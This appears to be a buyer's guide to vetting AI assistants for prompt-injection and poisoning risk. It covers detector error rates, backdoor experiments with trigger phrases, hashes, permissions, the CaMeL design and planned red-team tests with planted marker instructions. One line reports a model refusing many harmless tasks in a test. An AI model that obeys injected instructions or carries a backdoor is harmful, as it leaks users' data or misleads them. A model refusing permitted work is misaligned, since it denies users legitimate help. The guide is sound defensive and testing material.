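A program that expects a date can reject anything else, and parameterised queries protect a database even when a field accepts any text. Ordinary language, however, has no grammar that separates instructions from data. A customer's request to a sales manager for the latest price list is harmless, but the same sentence becomes an attack if the assistant obeys it. Checking the wording can't distinguish the two cases because it can't establish who is entitled to give the assistant orders.

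The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in a December 2025 article by David C that detectors, special training and labelling all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. Vendors should therefore put more effort into ordinary code that limits what the product can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. If a buyer can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

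David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues got past detectors support this concern. Many looked like routine office notes, including one disguised as a company rule about record-keeping for calendar changes. A detector strict enough to block that note would also block many genuine notes.

### How detectors work and what their scores hide

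Most detectors are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The detector scores each new text, typically between 0 and 1, and the program blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Some vendors instead ask a large general-purpose model whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't request. This can catch attacks that depend on meaning, but it is slower and costs more.

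A detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm about harmless text. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so either error rate means little without the other.

Published scores are also a poor guide to how well a detector will work in a particular product. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the material that AI agents read, such as calendar entries, bank records and confirmation messages. The table compares four of these detectors. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and BIPIA is an older test with instructions hidden in emails, tables and code.

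| Detector | False alarms on harmless AgentDojo material, at the normal threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught, with false alarms held at 1% | BIPIA attacks caught, with false alarms held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

PIGuard scores very well on BIPIA but is nearly useless on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data, which probably explains much of the gap. PIGuard also gave its maximum attack score to a harmless message confirming a password change. Horizon-Labs, whose training data resembled the text that agents read, did best on AgentDojo. All the attacks came from fixed lists, so an adaptive attacker would do better against every detector in the table.

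The false alarm rate also depends on the material. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of the AgentDojo material. One task can involve several pieces, and a single false alarm can stop the task, so this detector would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. A vendor that measured false alarms only on emails can't assume the same rate for calendar entries or database records.

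Detectors are especially likely to flag harmless text about security by mistake. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that did almost perfectly on a standard test but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related texts they had collected from public sources. They chose those texts to be difficult, so the rate in normal use would be lower. But the assistant may still keep blocking the phishing warnings that a buyer's IT department sends to staff.

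### A million documents and ten attacks

Suppose a vendor's product processes a million documents a day, ten of which are attacks. Its attack detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents.

On an average day it catches nine or ten of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 documents, which is about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real attacks is:

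$$\frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 999{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx 0.00095$$

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. The cause is the base rate, meaning how rare attacks are among all the documents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for intruders on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be. Here is what happens if the detector still catches 95% of attacks but raises fewer false alarms:

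| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

If a person spends two minutes on each of 10,000 alarms, the vendor needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to review them. If the program blocks flagged documents automatically, customers lose 10,000 legitimate documents a day. Customers will complain about those, while a missed attack may go unnoticed, so the vendor is under constant pressure to raise the detector's threshold, which lets more attacks through. PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks on AgentDojo when its false alarms were held to 1%, a rate that would still mean 10,000 false alarms a day in this example.

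Even a false-alarm rate of a few percent can be too high. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that an earlier detector, PromptGuard, wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs and caught 22.8% of attacks. It adds that probably no model provider would want to block so much legitimate use. PromptGuard's maker had reported a 1% false-alarm rate and a 71% detection rate on its own data.

False alarms are more likely with long documents, because many detectors check a document in short pieces and flag the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document that a detector checks in 402 pieces. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per piece, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰², or 98%. The true figure is probably lower, because the calculation treats the pieces as independent and pieces of one document tend to be similar.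 A buyer should still ask whether a vendor's false-alarm rate is per piece or per document.

A vendor can ease the pressure without raising the threshold by making false alarms less disruptive. For instance, the program could let the assistant summarise a flagged email with the send function switched off for that request, rather than block the email.

### What to ask for

The first thing to request is a diagram of every entry point with its checks. The vendor can add these to the data-flow drawing from its threat model. For the email assistant, the details might look like this:

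| Entry point | Checks before the model reads it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's typed question | Length limit, decoding, detector for jailbreaks | What if the employee pastes in a stranger's text? |
| Email text and subject line | Decoding, hidden-text removal, label, detector | Does the detector read the subject line? |
| Attachments | File type and size, text extraction, then as for email | What happens to a file that the program can't open? |
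| Images | Size, text extraction, then as for email | Can the vendor switch off image reading? |
| Calendar invitations | As for email | Did the vendor add these checks before release? |
| Stored documents | Checks on arrival and again on retrieval | Who can add documents? |

The ETSI standard requires developers to check and sanitise inputs, but only recommends that they document their safeguards and how these may fail. A vendor that follows the standard may therefore have the checks but not the diagram, which it should be able to draw in an afternoon.

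Next, the buyer should ask for false-alarm and miss rates on the vendor's own traffic at the current threshold. To estimate the false-alarm rate, staff can review a sample of flagged documents, use it to estimate how many flagged documents were harmless overall, and divide that by the number of documents scanned. Misses are harder to measure. In the example above, the detector misses about one attack in every two million documents, so reading a few thousand unflagged ones would almost certainly find nothing. Instead, the vendor has to plant test attacks in copies of realistic documents and count how many the detector catches. It should test each language the buyer uses separately, because detectors can be much weaker in some languages. If privacy rules stop the vendor from reading customers' email, the buyer can measure false alarms on its own mail during a trial.

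The buyer can also ask who can change the thresholds, and whether the vendor records each change with a name, a date and a reason. A sudden drop in false alarms may mean that the detector has improved or that somebody has loosened it, and comparing the miss rate before and after the change will show which. The buyer should also confirm that the detector actually blocks attacks. An older version of Microsoft's Azure documentation, *Content filtering*, describes a mode in which the optional detectors report an attack but let it through. This mode is useful for trying out a detector, but a vendor can forget to turn blocking on afterwards.

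A buyer can also ask what happens when the detector fails or takes too long. On Azure OpenAI, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes ahead without filtering and the response contains an error message. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message. A vendor that doesn't check may unknowingly run without a detector for hours. Stopping every request when the detector fails is safer but can make the whole product unavailable, so the right choice depends on the product. For the email assistant, a sensible compromise would be to keep answering questions but send nothing until the detector works again. The vendor can demonstrate its choice by switching the detector off in a test system while the buyer watches.

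Finally, the buyer should ask to see logs of blocked inputs. A useful entry records the time, the source, the detector's score and version, and what the program did next. If the log has been empty for months, the detector may not be running. The buyer can check by sending a test email that the detector should block, then asking to see the entry. David C also recommends logging the model's failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal them. These logs may contain customers' private messages, so a vendor can reasonably show them only under supervision or with the text removed.

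### When a detector is the only defence

Vendors have good reason to use a detector. They can put one in front of any model without retraining it, and small detectors cost little to run. Many real attackers will copy an attack they found online, and blocking them at low cost is worthwhile.

But the adaptive attacks showed that a detector won't stop a determined attacker, and adding more detectors helps only somewhat. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for AI agents that browse the web, a combination of detectors caught many more malicious emails and messages than the best single one, but its false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of safeguards.

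Suppose a vendor's only defence besides the model's own resistance is a detector that misses 5% of attacks. If an outsider sends 100 different malicious emails and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the model then obeys that email, the attacker can do anything the assistant has permission to do.

A buyer can see what depends on the detector by crossing it out wherever it appears in the vendor's threat model. Any row left without a control describes an attack that the vendor is relying on the model to resist. That may be acceptable for a tool that can only summarise public web pages, but not for an assistant that reads private email and sends messages. The buyer of such an assistant should ask for the send function to stay off until the vendor adds a control that works when the detector misses an attack, such as requiring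 the employee to approve each message.

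## Checking training data, model files and permissions

Switching off an email assistant's send function protects the buyer even when nobody recognises the attack. Several other measures also work without judging each input. They restrict who can change the training data, verify that the model file is genuine, and limit what an outsider can learn by sending queries and what the product can do. These measures are part of model hardening, which covers everything that makes a model and its surroundings harder to attack. Buyers can check some of them themselves.

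### How few poisoned documents are enough

An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute undermines the claim, which a vendor may make, that a training set is too large and too reputably sourced to be poisoned. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input.

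The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A model can therefore have a working backdoor even if the vendor is right that 99.99% of its training data is clean.

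The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the effect. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model, so a buyer's acceptance test would probably have missed the backdoor.

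The experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could compromise a leading commercial model. Those models are much larger, and writing gibberish is easy to learn. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that developers carry out later. In one test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

It is also unclear how often real attackers poison training data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, cites research in which about a quarter of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. Any such figure is uncertain because poisoning is hard to detect.

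### Records of where training data came from

A vendor will usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so it needs records that let it trace the data. Provision 5.2.4 of the ETSI standard covers both these records and hashes, which are codes for checking that a file is unaltered.

| Provision | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1 | Keep an audit trail of the system's design and maintenance plans | Make the documents available to operators and to those who control the data |
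| 5.2.4-1.1 | | Include the sources of training data, fine-tuning data and feedback, and the ways the system may fail |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release hashes for model components that others receive | |
| 5.2.4-2 | Document how the developer obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | | Record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection |
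| 5.2.4-3 | | Keep a log of changes to standing instructions and other settings |

Recording the download date is only recommended, but a record of the source is much less useful without it. Suppose an attacker buys a lapsed web domain in June and replaces its contents. A vendor that recorded only the address can't tell whether it downloaded the page in March, when it was harmless, or in July, after it was poisoned.

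A buyer can test the vendor's training data records by naming one source and asking whether it is in the data, when the vendor collected it, and which model versions used it. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples should be able to answer within a day. An application vendor that does no training can only pass on what the model's developer has published.

The vendor should also be able to show that nobody has tampered with the data since collection. It can store a hash of each file and compare it before every training run, and have another person approve any intended change. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that such comparisons don't reveal changes made before the source published the data. The vendor should keep earlier versions of the data and model so it can go back to a clean one if someone reports a problem.

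### Who can add examples

Fine-tuning data and user feedback deserve closer attention than the original training data, because they contain fewer examples and outsiders may be able to supply them. If the vendor of a CV-scoring tool retrains it on users' ratings, someone with several accounts could repeatedly rate the same kind of CV highly. The senders who tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter used the same idea.

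The poisoning experiment is a reason to ask how many examples one person or account can contribute before staff review them. The answer should be a number, because a percentage limit lets more examples through as the data set grows. But staying under 250 doesn't guarantee safety, because an attack on a different model or behaviour might need fewer examples.

The buyer can then ask for the list of people and programs with permission to change the training data, and compare it with the vendor's current staff list. Access reviewers often find former employees and forgotten test accounts. The buyer can also ask to watch someone without permission try to add a file. ETSI requires developers to keep training in a separate environment with restricted access, and to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback.

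Many vendors will answer questions about poisoning by saying that they screen their training data. Screening is worthwhile against clumsy tampering, but the vendor also needs to control where the data comes from and test the finished model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data, so screening each batch separately can miss it.

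### Comparing a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the vendor delivers a model for the buyer to run on its own computers, the buyer can check the file in four steps:

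1. Ask the vendor which model file the product loads, and who made it.
2. Find the hash on the model developer's own website. A hash that arrives in the same package as the file proves little, because anyone who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.
3. Calculate the hash of the delivered file. Windows, macOS and Linux all include a command for this.
4. Compare all 64 characters.

A hash mismatch can be innocent. Vendors often compress a model or convert it to another format, and fine-tuning also changes the file. A vendor that has done any of these should have a record of the original file's hash, the changes it made, and the hash of the result.

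The buyer of a hosted product has no model file to check. The vendor can calculate the file's hash on its live server during a video call, but the buyer has to trust that it is the live server. If the product uses another company's model through an API, the vendor has no file either, and the best available check is to look at the exact model version in the product's settings.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the published hash was made from. The hash will still match if the developer unknowingly trained a backdoor into the model. It will also match if an attacker took over the developer's website and replaced both the file and the hash. A digital signature protects against that attack because the developer makes it with a secret key, which the attacker would also have to steal. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

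### File formats, inventories and stolen models

Some model formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the file. Others, such as safetensors, hold only the model's parameters and some descriptive text. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends formats that can't run code, or a loading option that reads only the parameters, and notes that these rarely have significant disadvantages. A vendor that still loads older formats that can carry code from public websites should have a specific reason. The website's virus scan is a poor reason, because 2025 research found that malicious models continued to pass the checks on popular sharing platforms. A safe format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the parameters.

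The model is also only one of the product's many components. An inventory for the email assistant would list the model and its version, the detector, the program that extracts text from PDFs, the software libraries, the standing instructions and every connected service. ETSI requires the inventory to include the connections between components. An inventory is most useful when a component from another supplier is compromised. In 2024, for example, people who installed a published AI library unknowingly also installed cryptocurrency-mining software that attackers had added to it. The buyer can name a library and ask the vendor which releases of the product contained it, and in which version. A plain, up-to-date list is enough to answer that question, since standard formats for AI inventories are still emerging.

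Vendors that train or fine-tune a model also need to protect its parameters, often called its weights, from theft. A thief can test attacks on a stolen copy as often as necessary without anyone noticing. If the vendor fine-tuned the model on customers' emails, the copy may contain memorised pieces of them. The buyer can ask who can download the weights and ask to see the log of recent downloads. If a developer has already published the weights, the vendor doesn't need to keep them secret, but it still has to control who can replace the file on its server.

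### Limits on queries and answers

An attacker can copy a model without its file by training a substitute on the model's answers to enough queries. ETSI requires developers that offer an API to protect it against attack, and gives a rate limit as an example, but doesn't specify what the limit should be.

Suppose copying a model takes a million queries and the vendor limits each account to 1,000 a day. A single account would need almost three years, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish in a day. The vendor therefore also needs to check new accounts and look for groups of accounts that send similar queries. With the vendor's permission, the buyer can exceed the limit on a trial account to see whether the product refuses further queries and whether anyone at the vendor notices.

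The vendor can also reduce what each answer reveals. A fraud detector could return "review this payment" instead of a score of 0.8731. Fraud investigators may need the score to decide which payment to check first, so the vendor might show it only to them.

Rate limits are weaker protection for training data, because one well-chosen query may extract a memorised passage. Some vendors compare answers with the training text and block long exact matches, but this misses passages the model has slightly reworded. Keeping the information out of the training data is safer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends removing unnecessary details and making the rest anonymous where possible. An attacker can still extract data, but there is less to find. A buyer should ask whether its own emails or documents will enter anyone's training data and, if so, what the vendor removes first.

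### How one permission changes the worst outcome

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. ETSI requires least privilege and a risk assessment for an AI system's permissions on other systems. The buyer can often see these permissions directly, because its own administrator has to grant them when connecting the product to the company's email. Each permission should correspond to a function the buyer wants.

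The table shows what a single malicious email could do if the email assistant's model followed every instruction in it. It assumes that the vendor has blocked other ways for data to leave, such as images that load from outside addresses.

| What the assistant can do | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Read every mailbox and send messages to anyone | An outsider receives confidential email from the whole company |
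| Read the sales manager's mailbox and send messages to anyone | An outsider receives the manager's email, and the accounts department gets a false payment request in the manager's name |
| Read the sales manager's mailbox and save drafts | The manager believes a false summary, or sends a misleading draft without checking it |

The last two rows differ by one permission. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but without the permission the mail server blocks it from sending anything. The manager has to press "send" on each message, which adds little work for someone who sends 20 a day but a lot for a department that sends thousands.

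On the mail server, the buyer's administrator has to remove the assistant's permission to send email. Hiding a button in the product or telling the model never to send email leaves that permission in place. To check that the permission is gone, the vendor can try to send a message through the assistant's own account and show the buyer that the server rejects it.

If the assistant needs to send messages, the vendor can require a person to approve each one. The approval should apply to one exact message, so that nothing can change between approval and sending. Ma and Schmid (2026) built such a system in *SecureClaw*. A separate program, outside the model's control, records the recipient, content and other details of the approved request, and rejects the message if any of them have changed when it is about to be sent. The program also rejects approvals that have expired or already been used.

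Ma and Schmid tested the system on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks with a small model, GPT-4o mini. Four of 629 attacks succeeded (0.64%), compared with 31.48% for an unprotected agent. Without an attack, the agent completed 60.8% of its tasks, down from 70.1%. Automatic rules gave most of the approvals in these tests, and the system doesn't protect against a rule or a person approving the wrong thing. A buyer can test the approval step by asking the vendor to show, in a test system, what happens when the recipient is changed after approval.

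### CaMeL: choosing actions before reading the email

Permissions limit which actions are possible at all. A stricter design also prevents outside text from choosing among them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known example, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the sales manager asks the email assistant to summarise the newest enquiry and send the summary to a colleague:

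1. A planning model sees the manager's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: fetch the newest enquiry, summarise it, send the summary to the colleague.
2. An ordinary piece of software runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program reaches the summary, a second model reads the enquiry. This model has no access to tools and can only return text or data.
4. The software labels the result with its source and with the people who may read it.
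5. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against the company's rules, called policies. A policy might forbid sending internal information to an outsider.

If the enquiry contains a hidden instruction to send the price list to a stranger, the model that reads it may be fooled, but it cannot send email. The program has no step that sends the price list, and the enquiry cannot add one.

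Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on 16 AgentDojo banking tasks, three times each, with two different models. With CaMeL's policies on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished. With them off, five attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks with its policies on, compared with 67% and 71% for the two models with the policies off. The sample is small and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but they also cite a separate test on workplace-chat tasks in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

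The cost depends heavily on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested products in which one AI agent gives jobs to several others. They found that protecting each agent with CaMeL wasn't enough. One agent could copy text from a web page into its instructions to the next, which then treated the text as a trusted request. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data separately. The attack figures in the table are shares of 949 attacked tasks per model, run without any data policies.

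| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, probably because the test resembled an attack, and its completion figures leave those tasks out. Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write the whole program in advance. If an email turned out to refer to an attached contract and the program had no step for opening attachments, the agent couldn't add one.

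Other successors try to recover some of the lost usefulness. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that tests its program on made-up data first and can specify in advance which outside data to trust. It completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, a program checks the whole plan before the first action. If a plan would send a message to an outsider without approval, the program reports the step that broke the rule to the planning model, which can then correct it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click on a screen, which kept at most 57% of the leading models' normal performance.

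Few buyers will see a product with a full design of this kind. If a vendor claims that outside text can't choose actions, the buyer can ask to see everything the planning model received for one request. If the text of an email appears there, the claim is false. The software that enforces the separation also needs testing, since Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's software failed to track which data was untrusted.

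### Is it better to limit permissions or to have a resistant model?

Limits on what an assistant can do hold however cleverly an attacker writes. If the mail server blocks messages from the assistant, a new attack on the model won't get them sent. David C gives similar advice. Adaptive attacks got past most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and a better attack may appear the day after a vendor publishes its results. Buyers can also verify limits more easily than a model's resistance.

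Limits can make products less useful. With multi-CaMeL, the GPT-5.5 agent completed nearly a quarter fewer tasks in the test, and no attacks were prevented because none had worked without it. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 would resist a stronger, adaptive attacker. If a product can do little damage, a vendor might still reasonably decide that the added protection isn't worth completing fewer tasks.

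The more serious objection is that an attacker can misuse actions the product has to allow. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had changed the file. No permission was missing or excessive. Foerster and colleagues similarly showed that an advertisement resembling a cookie notice can trick screen agents. The agent's plan already included closing such notices, so it clicked the advertisement.

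Both objections are correct, but they apply to different kinds of harm. Permissions determine the worst an attack can do, while the model's resistance affects how often attacks succeed within those limits. A buyer should therefore insist on strict permissions wherever one mistake would be very harmful or impossible to undo, such as paying a new supplier or sending confidential files outside the company. Once the email assistant can't send email, the main remaining danger is a false summary. To avoid being misled by one, the manager relies on the model's resistance and on opening the original email before acting on anything important.

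## Testing the product and repeating the check after changes

Vendors choose which records and demonstrations to show, but a buyer can also gather evidence independently by reading public material and, with permission, attacking the product. The results go out of date when the product changes, so the buyer needs to know when to check again and have a contract that allows it.

### What a buyer can see from outside

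An hour or two of reading before the first meeting will usually produce better questions. These are the things to look for:

- **Vulnerability disclosure policy.** This tells outsiders how to report a security flaw and what the vendor will do about it. Many companies put the contact address in a file called security.txt on their website. The policy should say that the vendor accepts AI-specific flaws such as prompt injection. Otherwise, its staff may close such a report because the model "works as designed".
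- **Bug bounty.** Some vendors pay outsiders who report flaws, and publish a scope that lists which products and flaws qualify. A vendor can reasonably refuse to pay for every jailbreak that produces rude text. It has less reason to exclude an injection that makes an assistant send private email. If the scope leaves out the AI features, the bounty is no evidence about them.
- **Past security notices.** A notice shows what went wrong, how long the fix took and what the vendor changed. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, for example. Closing the route by which data left is a better fix than teaching a detector to recognise one more attack. A lack of notices proves little, because a vendor can fix a hosted product without telling anyone.
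- **The underlying model.** If the product pages don't name it, the vendor's list of subprocessors may. These are the other companies that handle customers' data. The list usually names the model's developer but not the version, which the buyer needs in order to find the right system card.
- **Release notes.** These show how often the product changes and which updates gave the model something new to read or do. The buyer can compare their dates with those on the threat model and test logs.

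Some buyers also pay for an outside scan of a vendor's systems. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Black Kite, a company that rates suppliers' security, found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies. This finding is a good reason to ask about patching, but a vendor can patch everything promptly and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in emails from strangers.

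### Running a test

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), published in April by a US coalition of healthcare organisations and their suppliers, advises buyers to test AI products against prompt injection before staff start using them. It bases the attacks on the threat model, and also recommends testing input checks, permissions and alerts. For the email assistant, a buyer could do this in six steps:

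1. Get written permission. Contracts often forbid customers to get round a product's safeguards, and a guide to AI contracts in the National Law Review recommends such a ban. An unannounced test could therefore breach the contract, and in some countries the law. The permission should cover the accounts, dates, types of attack and number of attempts. An application vendor should also confirm that the model developer's terms allow the test.

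2. Create a separate account with invented data. The buyer sets up a mailbox for an imaginary sales manager, with made-up customers and a made-up price list, and a second mailbox for the attacker. The version, settings and permissions should match those that staff will use.

3. Plant marker instructions. A marker asks for something harmless that is easy to recognise. One might ask the assistant to include an invented word in its summary, which tests whether the model obeys outside text. Another might ask it to send a message to the attacker's mailbox, which also tests the permissions and the approval step. The buyer puts markers in every place where outside content enters, including attachments, images and calendar invitations.

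4. Add ordinary emails. Some should contain genuine requests, such as a customer asking for a form by Friday. They show whether the assistant still does its job and how often it raises false alarms.

5. Record every attempt. The record gives the date, the version, the marker's location, the assistant's answer and any action it tried to take. If the model tried to send a message and the mail server blocked it, the attack beat the model but not the product, so the record needs a column for each. Someone should also read the apparent successes. An assistant that warns the user about a strange request may repeat the invented word without having obeyed.

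6. Ask the vendor what it noticed. It is best to agree on a period of two weeks and not say on which days the test will run, so that the vendor's staff aren't watching specially.

The fifth step requires seeing the assistant's actions, because its final answer may not show them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, addresses this in a contract clause. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause requires a system that works through intermediate steps to provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records. Other buyers can ask for the same.

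A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a pass may only mean that the buyer's attacks were weak. If the assistant follows an instruction in a stranger's email to add a harmless word, the buyer has seen the weakness directly. The same assistant might still refuse to send out a price list, so this failure doesn't prove that data would leak. If the assistant can send messages or make payments, it is worth hiring a specialist who can adapt the attacks to the product. Giving the specialist the threat model and the buyer's own results avoids paying for the same work twice. For a tool that only summarises public web pages, the buyer's own test is probably enough.

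### How many attempts to make

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the true success rate below about 1%, but only for attacks like those in the test. The most resistant model in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues gave in to 0.5% of attempts. A product with that success rate would survive 300 attempts without a single failure about 22% of the time:

$$0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$$

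Showing that the attack success rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 attempts with no successes. The attempts also have to differ, since sending the same email repeatedly tests only one attack.

At two minutes each, 300 attempts take ten hours by hand, although a short program can automate most of the work. A buyer with only two hours can make 60 attempts. If they all fail, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 5%, but this small test is still good at exposing a weak product. If one attack in ten works, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is 99.8%.

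### Open test kits

Researchers have published kits with ready-made scenarios and scoring, which save a tester from building everything. The comparison by Dziemian and colleagues covers these, among others:

| Kit | Attacks it tests | Kind of product |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Indirect prompt injection, including whether the agent hides the harm from the user | Agents that use tools, write code or control a screen |
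| AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ASB | Indirect prompt injection | Agents that use tools |
| WASP and OS-Harm | Indirect prompt injection | Agents that control a screen |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests from the user | Agents that use tools |

The Arena kit comes from the contest and has 41 scenarios, of which 18 involve tools, 15 coding and eight screen control. Its makers plan to update it every three months, and their comparison lists no regular updates for the other kits. They had an interest in making their own kit look best, but a kit's age matters because developers may have trained their models on older attacks. A buyer should check when the maintainers last updated a kit before relying on it.

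The Arena kit contains no attacks, so testers have to supply their own. The organisers published 95 attacks separately. All of them had worked on the open model Qwen, but none had worked on the closed models in the contest, so a result of 0% on one of those closed models would mean almost nothing. The organisers also offer to run their full set of attacks on request, which would be a much harder test.

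These kits mostly test a model in a simulated environment. They don't test an application vendor's detector or permissions unless the vendor connects them to the kit, so the buyer should ask whether it has. The scenarios can also give buyers ideas for manual tests. In one, an email agent looks for urgent messages, and the attacker wants it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A buyer can recreate this with invented emails, and it is a particularly good test for an assistant that can't send anything.

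### Why a passed review expires

The speakers in an SC Media webcast pointed out that a vendor can pass its annual review and then add AI features in a routine update a few months later. The buyer has already approved the product, so the update doesn't trigger a new review. One of the speakers co-founded Panorays, which sells software for checking suppliers and would benefit from more frequent checks, but anyone can confirm the problem in a few vendors' release notes. The speakers also recommend assessing each product separately, because a vendor may add AI to one and not another.

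The vendor may also replace the underlying model, since developers release new versions every few months. A newer model may well resist attacks better, but the vendor chose its standing instructions and other safeguards for the old one and has to test them again. New tools matter even if the model stays the same, because they change the worst damage a successful attack can do.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates may also return security settings to their defaults. Somebody may discover a new attack even when the product hasn't changed, so the council's sample contract requires vendors to test again after new AI vulnerabilities are identified, after model changes, and at least once a year.

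Here is how a year might go for a company that buys the email assistant:

| Month | Event | How the buyer finds out | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The buyer approves the assistant, which can save drafts but not send them | Its own assessment | Save the tests, results, settings and version numbers for later comparison |
| March | The vendor moves to a newer model | Notice from the vendor | The new model's system card; all the saved tests, plus some new attacks |
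| May | A routine update adds voicemail transcription | Release notes | The new row in the threat model; markers in recordings |
| June | An update switches the detector from blocking attacks to only reporting them | Monthly look at the settings | All other settings; the logs since the update |
| August | Researchers publish a flaw in a rival assistant | News | What the vendor tested in its own product; the same route, if the permission covers it |
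| September | The vendor offers a connection to the sales database | Request for a new permission | The worst outcome with the connection; the database's responses as a way in for attackers |
| October | The sales department wants the assistant to send messages | Internal request | The approval step; the full test, perhaps with a specialist |
| January | A year has passed | Calendar | The whole assessment, with current attacks |

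The buyer makes the October change, so the vendor would not have sent a notice about it. The amount of work also varies, since comparing the settings in June takes a few minutes, while testing the new model in March may take days. A buyer that repeated the whole assessment after every update would soon give up. It is more realistic to run a few saved tests after each update, add new ones when there is a new way for data to enter or leave the product, and repeat the full assessment only for a new model or an important new permission.

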